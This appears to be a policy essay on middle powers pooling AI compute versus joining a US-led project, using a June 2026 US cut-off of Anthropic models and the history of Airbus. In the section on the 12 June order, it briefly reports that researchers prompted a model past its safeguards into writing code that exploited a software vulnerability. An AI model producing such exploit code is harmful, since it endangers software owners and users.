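# Pooling AI compute and research among middle powers as an alternative to joining a leader's project

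## The choice facing states behind the AI leaders

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), pooling means that several middle powers put computers, researchers, data or money under a common plan to do what none of them could do alone. Middle powers are countries with real assets in AI but no developer at the frontier. Frontier models are those at or near the best capability available at the time, and companies in the United States and China build most of them. Those two countries are the leaders, with the United States ahead. A middle power that wants frontier AI has to get it from a leader, build it alone, or build it with other states.

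In January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, he urged middle powers to work together so that stronger states could not crush them by coercion. The commentary, published shortly before an AI summit in India that February, applied his argument to AI and ended by paraphrasing Carney's point that middle powers that are not at the table will be on the menu. Detailed plans for such cooperation on AI already existed. Two months before Davos, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a partnership to build frontier models.

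Sources disagree about who counts as a middle power. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, apply the term to any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how others deploy the models. Their definition includes Kenya and Brazil. Abecassis and colleagues prefer the term "AI bridge powers" and use a narrower definition that requires engineers, data and computing infrastructure, though less than frontier development needs. The narrower definition is more useful for pooling because a state must have resources to contribute. France and Canada are at the upper end of the group. The French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place them below the frontier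 because outside estimates of the computation used to build their models fall short of the threshold in California's frontier AI law.

### What the middle powers hold

Europe's strongest bargaining asset is the Dutch firm ASML, the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on chips, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. A supply that others need and few can provide is called a chokepoint. The Brookings study *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that American export rules reach some chip-making equipment that foreign firms make with American technology, so the Dutch government does not control this chokepoint alone. Europe also has money, a continental market and large industrial customers, but the money is hard to access because the European Union's long-term budget needs the consent of every member state.

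South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip, and Japan contributes chip materials, precision engineering and robotics. Korean developers also released eight notable AI models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to a count by Korea's science ministry based on a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Brookings judges the Korean models weaker than the best American and Chinese systems but impressive for the money spent.

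Canada and Britain have strong AI talent. Montreal has Mila, the research institute of Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the Blueprint. Britain has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and London is home to Google DeepMind, whose researchers work for an American company. It is unclear how many such people a pooled project could recruit. Abecassis and colleagues took the 100 most-cited researchers whom Google Scholar tags with "machine learning" and found that 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. That count would include a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California as well as a Parisian who never left. It shows a large diaspora but not whether any of them would return.

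Norway and Australia would contribute sites and energy, since Norway has hydropower and Australia has land and sun. Electricity matters more each year. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate that the leading system needed 300 megawatts in March 2025 and, if the trend holds, will need 9 gigawatts in 2030, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. But hosting a system does not give a country control of it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish where a firm is headquartered from where it produces. Swiss firms hold nine positions in the AI supply chain while Swiss territory hosts one, and Vietnamese firms hold one while Vietnamese territory hosts four. Neither headquarters nor production gives a government control by itself. A Norwegian data centre full of American-owned chips would give Norway's government planning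 powers and a tax base to bargain with, but the owner would still control the chips.

No middle power has a frontier AI developer or a domestic substitute for American AI processors. Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note that sufficient computing power means, in practice, American chips. Those chips come mostly from Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Ten states buying Nvidia chips together might get a better price and earlier delivery, but they would still depend on American technology. Noetra, a Japanese venture backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which Brookings notes will remain under American jurisdiction in Japan.

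No one outside the two leaders spends on the same scale. Brookings expects capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to pass $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

### How the compute is distributed

Compute means the specialised chips, and the time on them, that developers use to train and run AI models. Because chips differ in power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would perform as many operations per second. Abecassis and colleagues put the United States at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, China at 231,000, and the other six G7 countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) at 79,000 together. The American figure is almost fourteen times the combined figure for those six G7 countries. Colossus, a single data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips of the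 H100 generation in March 2025, more than twice the six countries' recorded total.

The recorded figures come from Pilz, Rahman and colleagues' *GPU Clusters* (2025), a dataset that lists only large installations for which its compilers found public evidence. It covers an estimated 10 to 20% of world capacity, and Epoch AI, its publisher, has since retired it. The three totals in the Blueprint add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at 17.1 million, about twelve times as many. The 79,000 figure therefore doesn't measure how many chips six governments could bring to a common project.

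The data are thinnest for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese entries as lower bounds. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, nearly three times the Blueprint's figure for the whole country. Epoch estimates that these smuggled chips are about a third of China's actual total, which implies a total near 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, including chips that Chinese users rent abroad, but describes this as accurate only to within a factor of ten.

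The shares have held up far better than the counts. New estimates that Epoch AI published in October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production data, put 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

| Estimate | What it measures | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Performance of known large installations | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
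| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI compute by final location since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

The last column overstates what the middle powers could pool. It is the remainder after subtraction, so it includes every other country, many of which would never join a common project. It also counts machines by location, though many of them serve distant customers or belong to foreign firms. Epoch estimates that the five American companies Brookings counts owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Governments own little anywhere. Pilz and colleagues found that the public sector's share of AI supercomputing had dropped below 20% worldwide by 2025, and a government can pledge to a pool only what it owns or can rent.

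Buyers who delay also fall behind. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, an order equal to 5% of a quarter's sales today would equal 2% in a year and less than 1% in two. A consortium that takes two years to agree on a purchase would have to buy about six times as much computing power to get the same share of sales.

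### Why pooling helps training more than use

The economic case for pooling rests on the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Training, the process that produces the model, requires a very large, concentrated outlay, which is the same whether a thousand people use the result or a billion. Running the finished model costs a little for every request, so the total grows with the number of users. Abecassis and colleagues argue from this difference that states can share the cost of training, while the cost of running the model depends on each country's users, wherever they are.

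Suppose that training a model costs 10 units and that each of five states then spends 4 units a year running it for its own population. If each state builds its own model, the five spend 50 on training and 20 on use, or 70 in all. If they share one model, they spend 10 on training and still 20 on use, or 30 in all. Each state's bill falls from 14 units to 6, and all of the saving comes from training. If the number of users doubled, the cost of use would double under both plans, and sharing would save nothing on it. Alternatively, five states that were each ready to spend 10 on training could put 50 into a more ambitious model that none of them could have afforded alone.

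Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the leading training run of 2025 cost about $480 million and project a cost of $6.6 billion for 2028, though Epoch AI warns that the method behind such figures is unreliable. Developers also have to pay for experiments, failed attempts and several runs for each new generation of models.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares pooling with building a frontier model alone, which hardly any middle power would do. The 50 units in the example are therefore money that nobody was going to spend. Without pooling, these states would more likely buy from an American company, which makes the same kind of saving on a larger scale because it spreads its training costs over customers around the world. Compared with buying, pooling is an added expense for most states, and it is justified only if it provides something that a purchase does not, such as access that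 no foreign government can cut off.

The sum also leaves out the difficulty of acting together. Chips spread across five countries do not work as well as a single machine. Developers can spread training over several sites, but Abecassis and colleagues accept that concentrated compute will keep some performance advantage, so only one country would get the main facility. Brookings complains that European governments already compete over where the compute goes, who leads and who pays.

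### The courses open to a middle power

A state behind the leaders has five main courses, and it can follow more than one at a time.

- It can buy access to a leader's closed models. This is cheap to start, but the seller or the seller's government can end it, as happened in June 2026, when an American export-control directive led the developer Anthropic to suspend two models for all users.
- It can use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run them. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, but the next version may never come out. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag behind closed models at three months for some capabilities in one passage and at more than six months in another.
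- It can back a national company. Control stays closer to home, and the state bears the fixed cost of training without partners.
- It can join a leader's project: a shared AI programme, or a scheme of access to models, that the leading state hosts and controls and that others enter on its terms.
- It can pool with other middle powers and own a share of whatever they build.

Abecassis and colleagues rate these courses in a table for competitiveness, sovereignty and cost, and pooling scores well on all three. The authors favour pooling, and the ratings are their own judgement. The table also omits joining a leader's project, the course most likely to tempt a close American ally. ECFR considers a special relationship with a leader but rejects it, arguing that the leader could use the dependence to coerce its partner.

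Much of the case for pooling therefore depends on bargaining, where a party's outside option is what it can get if the talks fail. An outside option can strengthen a party's position even if it is never used, but only if the other side believes it could be, and one that is still being built helps much less. A pooled laboratory might give middle powers such an option in talks with Washington, even if its model were somewhat worse than the American ones. However, they already have an alternative in Chinese open-weight models, which come close to the frontier at very low cost. Brookings cites this as a reason not to spend heavily on another general-purpose model. Pooling improves a state's bargaining position only to the extent that the pooled model is better or more trusted than the best free one.

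Airbus, the satellite systems Intelsat and Galileo, and the European and Canadian ventures of the past two years bear on whether pooling gets middle powers better terms from the leaders and whether it makes worldwide agreement on AI harder. Abecassis and colleagues expect a joint project to give its members a say in rules they would otherwise have to accept, and to strengthen the case for international cooperation. The project would also add another frontier developer, whose owners would have spent billions to catch up and would have to consent to any limit.

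## What joining the leader would mean: American offers and the June 2026 cut-off

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, an academic at the University of Cambridge, proposes a leader's project that allies could join. The American government, allied democracies and Western companies would train frontier models together. The allies would include Britain, EU states, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the companies could include Nvidia, ASML, OpenAI and Anthropic.

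Belfield thinks the project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, because he assumes training costs will keep rising as they have for a decade. Governments would probably borrow to pay their shares, and companies and large investors would also contribute money. Allies would also bring the lithography machines, chips, researchers and cheap electricity that the United States needs. The computing clusters would be in the United States, where American security agencies would guard them and vet the staff.

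In return, allies would get to use the models but would have little formal power over them. Belfield thinks decisions by unanimity, simple majority or votes weighted by contribution are all unlikely, because each could produce deadlock or leave Washington outvoted. He expects the American government to decide after notifying or consulting its partners, who could object or leave. His template is the F-35 fighter programme, which sorts allies into three tiers according to how much they paid, how much technology they receive and how early they get access.

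For an ally worried about a cut-off, the form of access to the models matters more than the voting rules. Users in member countries could send requests over the network to a model running in the American facility, as customers of closed models do today. Alternatively, the project could transfer the model's weights (its trained parameters) to a licensed company or agency in each member country, which would run the model there. An international agency could monitor the licence-holders to prevent copying or dangerous modification, much as inspectors monitor nuclear power stations that receive enriched uranium.

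Belfield ranks the allied project against a purely private one and a purely national one on seven properties.

| Properties | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy, safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Avoiding hostile rivalry, keeping the peace, resisting misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

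The allied project ranks first on five of the seven properties. Belfield reasons that several governments would have to share and discuss evidence before acting, and that they could hardly plan a surprise attack in secret, which should reassure rivals. The allied project ranks behind a national project on security because more partners mean more chances for espionage.

These ranks are Belfield's own judgement on questions where, he says, the field has no consensus. None of the seven properties concerns whether members keep their access, and the ranking does not include an allied project without the United States, yet these are the things a middle power most needs to know about. In his text, Belfield calls such a project very much a second-best for the allies, though one that might give them some leverage over Washington. He adds in a footnote that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists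 to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States denied them the bomb after the war.

### The coalition idea at Evian and the programme in force

A looser idea came up on 17 June 2026, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis asked for an American-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman did too. It also cites a CNBC source who said Amodei wanted members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and components that excludes China, and the risks of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

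Carney said yes, according to a report based on unnamed sources. That answer is compatible with his appeal at Davos, but it suggests that the American option remains attractive even to the best-known advocate of cooperation among middle powers.

Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said on the record after the lunch that the United States would lead a forum of democratic countries on safety standards. He said such standards would be a pathway to continued access to frontier models. If that describes the bargain correctly, allies would adopt standards drawn up under American leadership and keep using American products, but they would own no part of the models. However, Lehane speaks for a company that sells access, and the lunch produced no binding commitments.

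The official programme open to allies is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates joined later. It covers AI supply chains, from minerals to chips, and its stated aim is to reduce dependence on suppliers that could use their position for coercion. Members do not train a model together. For access to models and data centres, the administration prefers bilateral deals, often with American developers as parties, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

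### The order of 12 June and the return of access

The Evian lunch took place five days after the American government cut off every country in the room from two of the world's most capable models. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for organisations to find and fix flaws in important software. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

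Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and demanded that it take both models down within 90 minutes. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

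The government gave no details of its security concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The company said it then tested older and weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. Anthropic is an interested party, but it also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre had judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

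Foreign users lost access to Fable three days after its release. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost it overnight. Foreign members of Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos as well. Accounts conflict on whether the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among them. Chatham House writes that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation and that the EU lost it days later. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes ENISA both as still in talks and as already cut off.

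Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House to restore British access. An unnamed source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In the New York Post's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), an unnamed administration official called exempting even a G7 ally "completely illogical". City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials indicated they were more likely to lift the order for the whole world than for one country.

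The EU also appealed to Washington, since Anthropic could not lawfully restore access by itself. At Evian, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, looked for a way to release the models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Newsday reports that he also warned that American firms could lose value if they abruptly cut off access, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

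Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Project Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait longer, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says only that the company was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos to them. Anthropic also promised American agencies earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, staff for joint research and computing power. The published commitments include no equivalent for any allied government.

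### What the episode shows

Europeans had often talked of an American "kill switch" in the months before the order, and many politicians there concluded that it had now been used. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) interprets the order as part of the contest with China. It argues that Washington wanted to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, and was willing to shut out friendly countries to do so. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

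A second interpretation is that the cause was domestic. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) finds it plausible that the government wanted to block Fable for everybody, Americans included, and used export controls because they were the tool available. During hours of calls on 12 June, officials first asked Anthropic to take the model down altogether, which fits this account. So does the fact that the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were still in court. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers considers comparable to Fable, stayed open to foreigners throughout. Axios also blamed personality clashes between officials and the company, although Willison (2026), who praises the story, calls it gossip from unnamed insiders.

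The evidence better supports the view that the cut-off arose from a domestic dispute, since a government trying to keep allies away from frontier AI would probably not have left a comparable model on sale. But this should not reassure allies much. If officials used export law in a dispute with an American company, every foreign customer could lose access because of disputes that have nothing to do with them. Good conduct does not protect them either, since Britain lost access even after helping to test the model.

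The cut-off lasted only three weeks for the public model, which deserves some weight. AI Frontiers predicted on 19 June that access would return, partly because the order also locked out foreign researchers whom Anthropic needs, and judged the economic damage to Europe modest because other models could do most of the same work. Cyber-defence was the exception, and access there returned most slowly for foreigners, so the three-week figure does not apply to an allied agency that wanted Mythos to find holes in its own networks. On 1 July a European Commission spokesman still hoped to intensify talks with Anthropic about Mythos and said that the EU was using an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the meantime.

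### Whether membership would have protected an ally

Foreign customers in June had contracts with Anthropic, which had to obey the US government. Anthropic publicly objected to the order but complied the same day, and customers could complain only to the company. A joint project would differ because the US government, which issues export orders, would itself have signed the agreement, so an ally could hold it to its promise.

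Belfield's partnership would use little of that advantage. The clusters would be on American soil and Washington would make the final decision, so an ally that reached the model over the network would have had no more protection on 12 June than any subscriber. Consultation might have given it some warning. If it had withdrawn from the project in protest, it would have left behind the machines it had helped to pay for. Its scientists might have fared worse than its users, because an order against foreign nationals inside the United States would have barred them from their own laboratory.

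Britain, Japan, South Korea, Israel and India all belonged to Pax Silica, an American programme, on 12 June, and all lost access with the rest. The comparison is imperfect, because Pax Silica never promised anyone a model. But their loss of access suggests that partnership is worth little unless the agreement contains specific rights, and the events of June indicate which rights are needed.

| What happened in June 2026 | What a member would need in the agreement |
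|---|---|
| The models ran on machines outside the users' control | The weights, held on the member's territory and on hardware that needs no foreign permission to run |
| The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's staff | An exemption in American export law for members' nationals |
| The government gave no details in its letter, and the order took effect at once | Written reasons, a notice period and a joint technical review with a deadline |
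| American organisations regained Mythos 5 first | Suspensions that start and end on the same day for American and allied users |
| Anthropic and the US government settled the conditions for the return | A seat in any talks about restoring access |

Belfield's second form of access would at least partly supply the first of these rights. A Canadian agency with the weights on Canadian computers could have kept using the model after 12 June, though it would have depended on Washington for the next version. In the same paper, Belfield also discusses discouraging smuggling with chips that slow down or stop unless their built-in processor has a regularly renewed certificate. If the United States alone issued these certificates, however, it could also stop a lawful copy of the model from running in Ottawa.

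The other rights would be hard to win, and Washington could easily weaken them. It could revoke an exemption set by regulation as quickly as it issued the June order, so the exemption would have to be in a statute or a treaty. Washington would almost certainly insist on an exception for emergencies, which could have covered the June case because it described that case as a threat to national security. A duty to give written reasons would still have been useful, because the dispute depended on a technical claim that outsiders could have checked within days.

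The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recommends a more modest arrangement, a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they cause a rupture. That might have spared Britain and the EU their weekend of telephone calls, but members could only raise their concerns there and would have no right to the model. AI Frontiers goes a little further, saying that European leaders could have sought guaranteed early access. Neither explains why an administration that refused Britain an exemption would grant a standing one to allies that had nothing to withhold and no alternative.

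### What Washington has asked of allies since

The administration has since been more specific about what it wants from allies than about what they will receive. In early July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the White House now judges partners by how they help the United States win the AI race, and that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access again. Trump told Axios that America was leading everybody by a lot and that Europe was "losing their way entrepreneurially". The EU and several of its members had already moved closer to the American programme by joining Pax Silica in late June, while the order was still in force.

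Some partners have tried to state their own terms. The Commission's spokesman said that European legislation was not up for negotiation. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that trusted partners help set the controls, instead of having a rule imposed on them, so that all apply similar standards.

British access changed twice more in the autumn. In late September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Testers need a model before its release for their work to be of much use, so even a temporary hold can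 prevent useful testing. The reversal left the developers free to cooperate with the institute again, but gave Britain no right to their cooperation.

On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration under Pax Silica. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to act together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI supply chains rely on. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) quotes a State Department release describing the result as a foundation on which partner nations can "innovate, invest, and grow". The signatories will set up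 working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign a week later.

None of these accounts of the declaration mentions a guarantee of access to American models, and press reports up to mid-November describe no other agreement that contains one. The White House runs a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies new models before the public gets them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports confusion over its rules, and a company's place on a list would give its home government no rights. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios in July that he expected governments to join Pax Silica, use American systems where they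 could, and build around the rest. Cohere would profit from that choice, but many of those governments had already joined Pax Silica by November.

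## Airbus: how European states built a rival to Boeing

European governments faced a similar choice over airliners in the 1960s, when American companies dominated the market and no European firm could match them alone. Several governments pooled money and factories in Airbus, which now delivers more large passenger jets than Boeing. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) uses Airbus as the template for a public AI company. Airbus took 12 years from the first agreement to reach large sales and 36 to overtake Boeing, and the United States disputed its subsidies for much of that time.

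### Separate makers and the decision to combine

In the 1960s, British, French and Dutch firms each designed their own jets, most of which sold in small numbers. According to *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988), deliveries of three British jets, the Trident, the VC10 and the BAC One-Eleven, totalled 402 by the end of 1984. Boeing delivered 1,834 aircraft of a single type, the 727. European makers together supplied about 17% of the large passenger jets delivered in the 1960s.

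The French, German and British governments feared that the new Boeing 747 would make American dominance permanent, according to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*. They wanted to keep the industrial jobs their national firms provided, and no private investor would finance a direct competitor. American Compass, a think tank that favours industrial policy, concludes that pooling was the only option. The three governments set up a working group on a wide-bodied airliner in 1965 and agreed in 1967 to pay its full development cost, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. Britain and France were each to pay 37.5% and Germany 25%.

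Britain withdrew in 1969. The aircraft had no firm orders, and the British engine maker Rolls-Royce had committed to an engine for a competing American jet, the Lockheed TriStar. France and Germany continued as equal partners and chose American engines from General Electric. The British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor and built the wings, so the project kept the British skills it needed most. Britain returned in 1979, once the aircraft had begun to sell, and the state-owned British Aerospace took a 20% share.

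In December 1970 the French and German partners founded Airbus Industrie as a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form that lets companies run a joint activity while keeping their own assets and accounts. Spain joined soon afterwards. Airbus Industrie sold the aircraft and coordinated the work, while the member companies owned the factories and sold parts to the consortium. Governments could therefore cooperate without merging their national firms. But each member was both an owner and a supplier, which gave it a reason to hide its true costs from the others.

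The partners divided the work by component. American Compass (2023) lists the contributions to the first aircraft, the A300. French firms made the cockpit, control systems and parts of the fuselage, German firms made other parts of the fuselage, and the British made the wings. Dutch industry supplied moving wing parts such as flaps, and Spain supplied the horizontal tail. Final assembly was in Toulouse.

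### The A300's slow start

The A300 was smaller than the American wide-bodied jets and had a shorter range, but it was cheaper to operate than smaller single-aisle jets. No other manufacturer offered a similar plane until 1982. Even so, airlines took only 57 from 1974 to 1978, and at one point Airbus went more than a year without a new order.

Airbus's prospects changed when Eastern Air Lines, an American carrier, bought its planes. In 1977 Airbus lent Eastern four A300s for a six-month trial at almost no charge, and in 1978 Eastern ordered 23. Other airlines saw that a large American carrier with no political reason to buy European trusted the aircraft and the company behind it. Airbus delivered 155 A300s between 1979 and 1982. Then Boeing introduced the 767, a close substitute, and A300 deliveries fell from 46 in 1982 to 21 in 1983.

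Works in Progress considers attention to customers the biggest single reason for Airbus's success. Other European projects of the period also had state money, but France's Mercure jet reached only ten deliveries and the supersonic Concorde did little better. In the 2005 essay *National and European Champions*, Seabright describes Concorde as driven more by engineers than by customers, and thinks Airbus learned from Concorde's mistakes.

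| Period | All European makers' share of deliveries | Airbus's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–69 | 17% | none |
| 1970–79 | 13% | 3% |
| 1980–84 | 18% | 12% |

These shares, calculated from Baldwin and Krugman's figures, are based on the number of aircraft, so a 747 counts the same as a small jet. Europe's total share fell in the consortium's first decade because sales of the older national models dropped faster than A300 sales grew. Airbus had about a quarter of the market in the 1990s and about half in the 2000s and 2010s, according to the manufacturers' own delivery counts. It first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003.

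By then the partners had given up the consortium structure. The French, German and Spanish companies merged into EADS in 2000, and Airbus became an ordinary company the next year, with EADS holding 80% and Britain's BAE Systems 20%. Three decades after Airbus was founded, a single management could see all the costs. BAE sold its stake in 2006.

### Launch aid and the learning curve

Governments paid for much of the development through loans called launch aid. American Compass reports that these loans had better terms than commercial ones, were repayable through a royalty on aircraft sales, and had passed $22 billion in total by 2018.

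Suppose a government lends €1 billion for a new aircraft, and the maker agrees to pay €4 million for each one it sells. If the maker sells 25 a year and the first year's payment arrives six years after the loan, the state recovers its €1 billion 15 years after the loan, once 250 aircraft have been sold. If sales stop at 100, the state receives €400 million and taxpayers lose the other €600 million, because the maker owes nothing on aircraft it never sells. If sales continue past 250 and the contract still requires the payments, the state receives more than it lent.

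But the state also has to pay interest on the money it borrowed. The last column of this table shows what the payments are worth at the date of the loan if interest is 5%.

| Aircraft sold | Total paid to the state | Value at the date of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €400 million | €278 million |
| 250 | €1,000 million | €605 million |
| 525 | €2,100 million | €1,005 million |

On these terms the state breaks even only after 21 years of sales. The maker can therefore repay the loan in full and still have received a large subsidy. European governments and Boeing disagreed in roughly this way over the A300, with the governments stressing the repayment and Boeing the subsidy. Baldwin and Krugman describe the aid as nominally debt but closer to equity, because Airbus had to repay it only to the extent that it made a profit.

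Some governments took on other risks. Gernot Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute, notes that German Airbus had exchange-rate guarantees. Airlines paid for aircraft in dollars while German workers earned marks, so without a guarantee a fall in the dollar could have wiped out the profit on a sale.

Support had to last a long time because of the learning curve. Workers and managers get better at building an aircraft as they build more of it. Baldwin and Krugman use an industry estimate that direct production costs fall by 0.2% for every 1% increase in the total number built, or about 13% each time the total doubles. If the tenth aircraft costs $100 million to build, the 320th costs $50 million.

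Suppose the maker sells every aircraft for $60 million. It loses money on each of roughly the first 130 and profits on each one after that. The profits cancel the early losses only after almost 400 aircraft, and even then the maker has recovered none of its development costs. The early losses are an investment in lower costs that makes sense only for a company that can stay in business long enough to benefit.

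Airbus made its first operating profit in 1990, twenty years after its launch, according to American Compass. Private lenders would have struggled to wait that long. Seabright remarks that open-ended funding usually ruins state projects but may suit aerospace, because success there depends on focus and commitment.

### Whether it paid

Baldwin and Krugman simulated competition between the A300 and the 767. They assumed that the two aircraft were perfect substitutes, that each cost $1.5 billion to develop, and that each maker chose its output while taking its rival's as given. They then adjusted the model until it matched prices and market shares in 1984, and ran it again without Airbus.

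In the version they consider more realistic, Boeing would have charged about $70 million for a 767 in the early 1980s without Airbus in the market, compared with about $50 million with it. The table gives the effects of Airbus's entry in 1974 dollars, with future amounts discounted at 5% a year. It counts both airlines and their passengers as consumers.

| Who | Gain or loss from Airbus's entry |
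|---|---|
| European taxpayers | –$1.5 billion |
| European consumers | +$1.4 billion |
| American consumers | +$2.3 billion |
| Consumers elsewhere | +$1.8 billion |
| Boeing | –$5.3 billion |

Europe as a whole nearly broke even, losing $37 million. The United States had a net loss of about $3 billion, and the rest of the world gained without paying anything. These results add up to a loss of about $1.2 billion for the world, partly because two makers each paid for development and neither built enough aircraft to get the full benefit of learning.

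The result for Europe depends heavily on the discount rate. Europe gains about half a billion dollars at 3% and loses almost $0.9 billion at 10%. The result also depends on how strongly airlines are assumed to respond to prices, which Baldwin and Krugman had to infer because they found no direct estimate. Richard Harris, who commented on the paper in the same volume, objected that they had deduced the size of the subsidy from the model instead of measuring it, and treated Boeing as unsubsidised despite its defence contracts. Another commentator, Catherine Mann, pointed out that what a manufacturer learns from one aircraft carries over to the next, so a study of the A300 alone misses part of the benefit to Europe.

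Neven and Seabright (1995) also used a simulation in *European Industrial Policy* and reached a more favourable answer. Seabright reports ten years later that they had expected a comfortable return on the public money. Most of the benefit came from profits Boeing would otherwise have made. Airlines gained only modestly, because the makers lost economies of scale and Airbus weakened McDonnell Douglas, the other American maker, which Boeing took over in 1997. Seabright doubts that American competition authorities would have allowed the takeover if Airbus had not existed.

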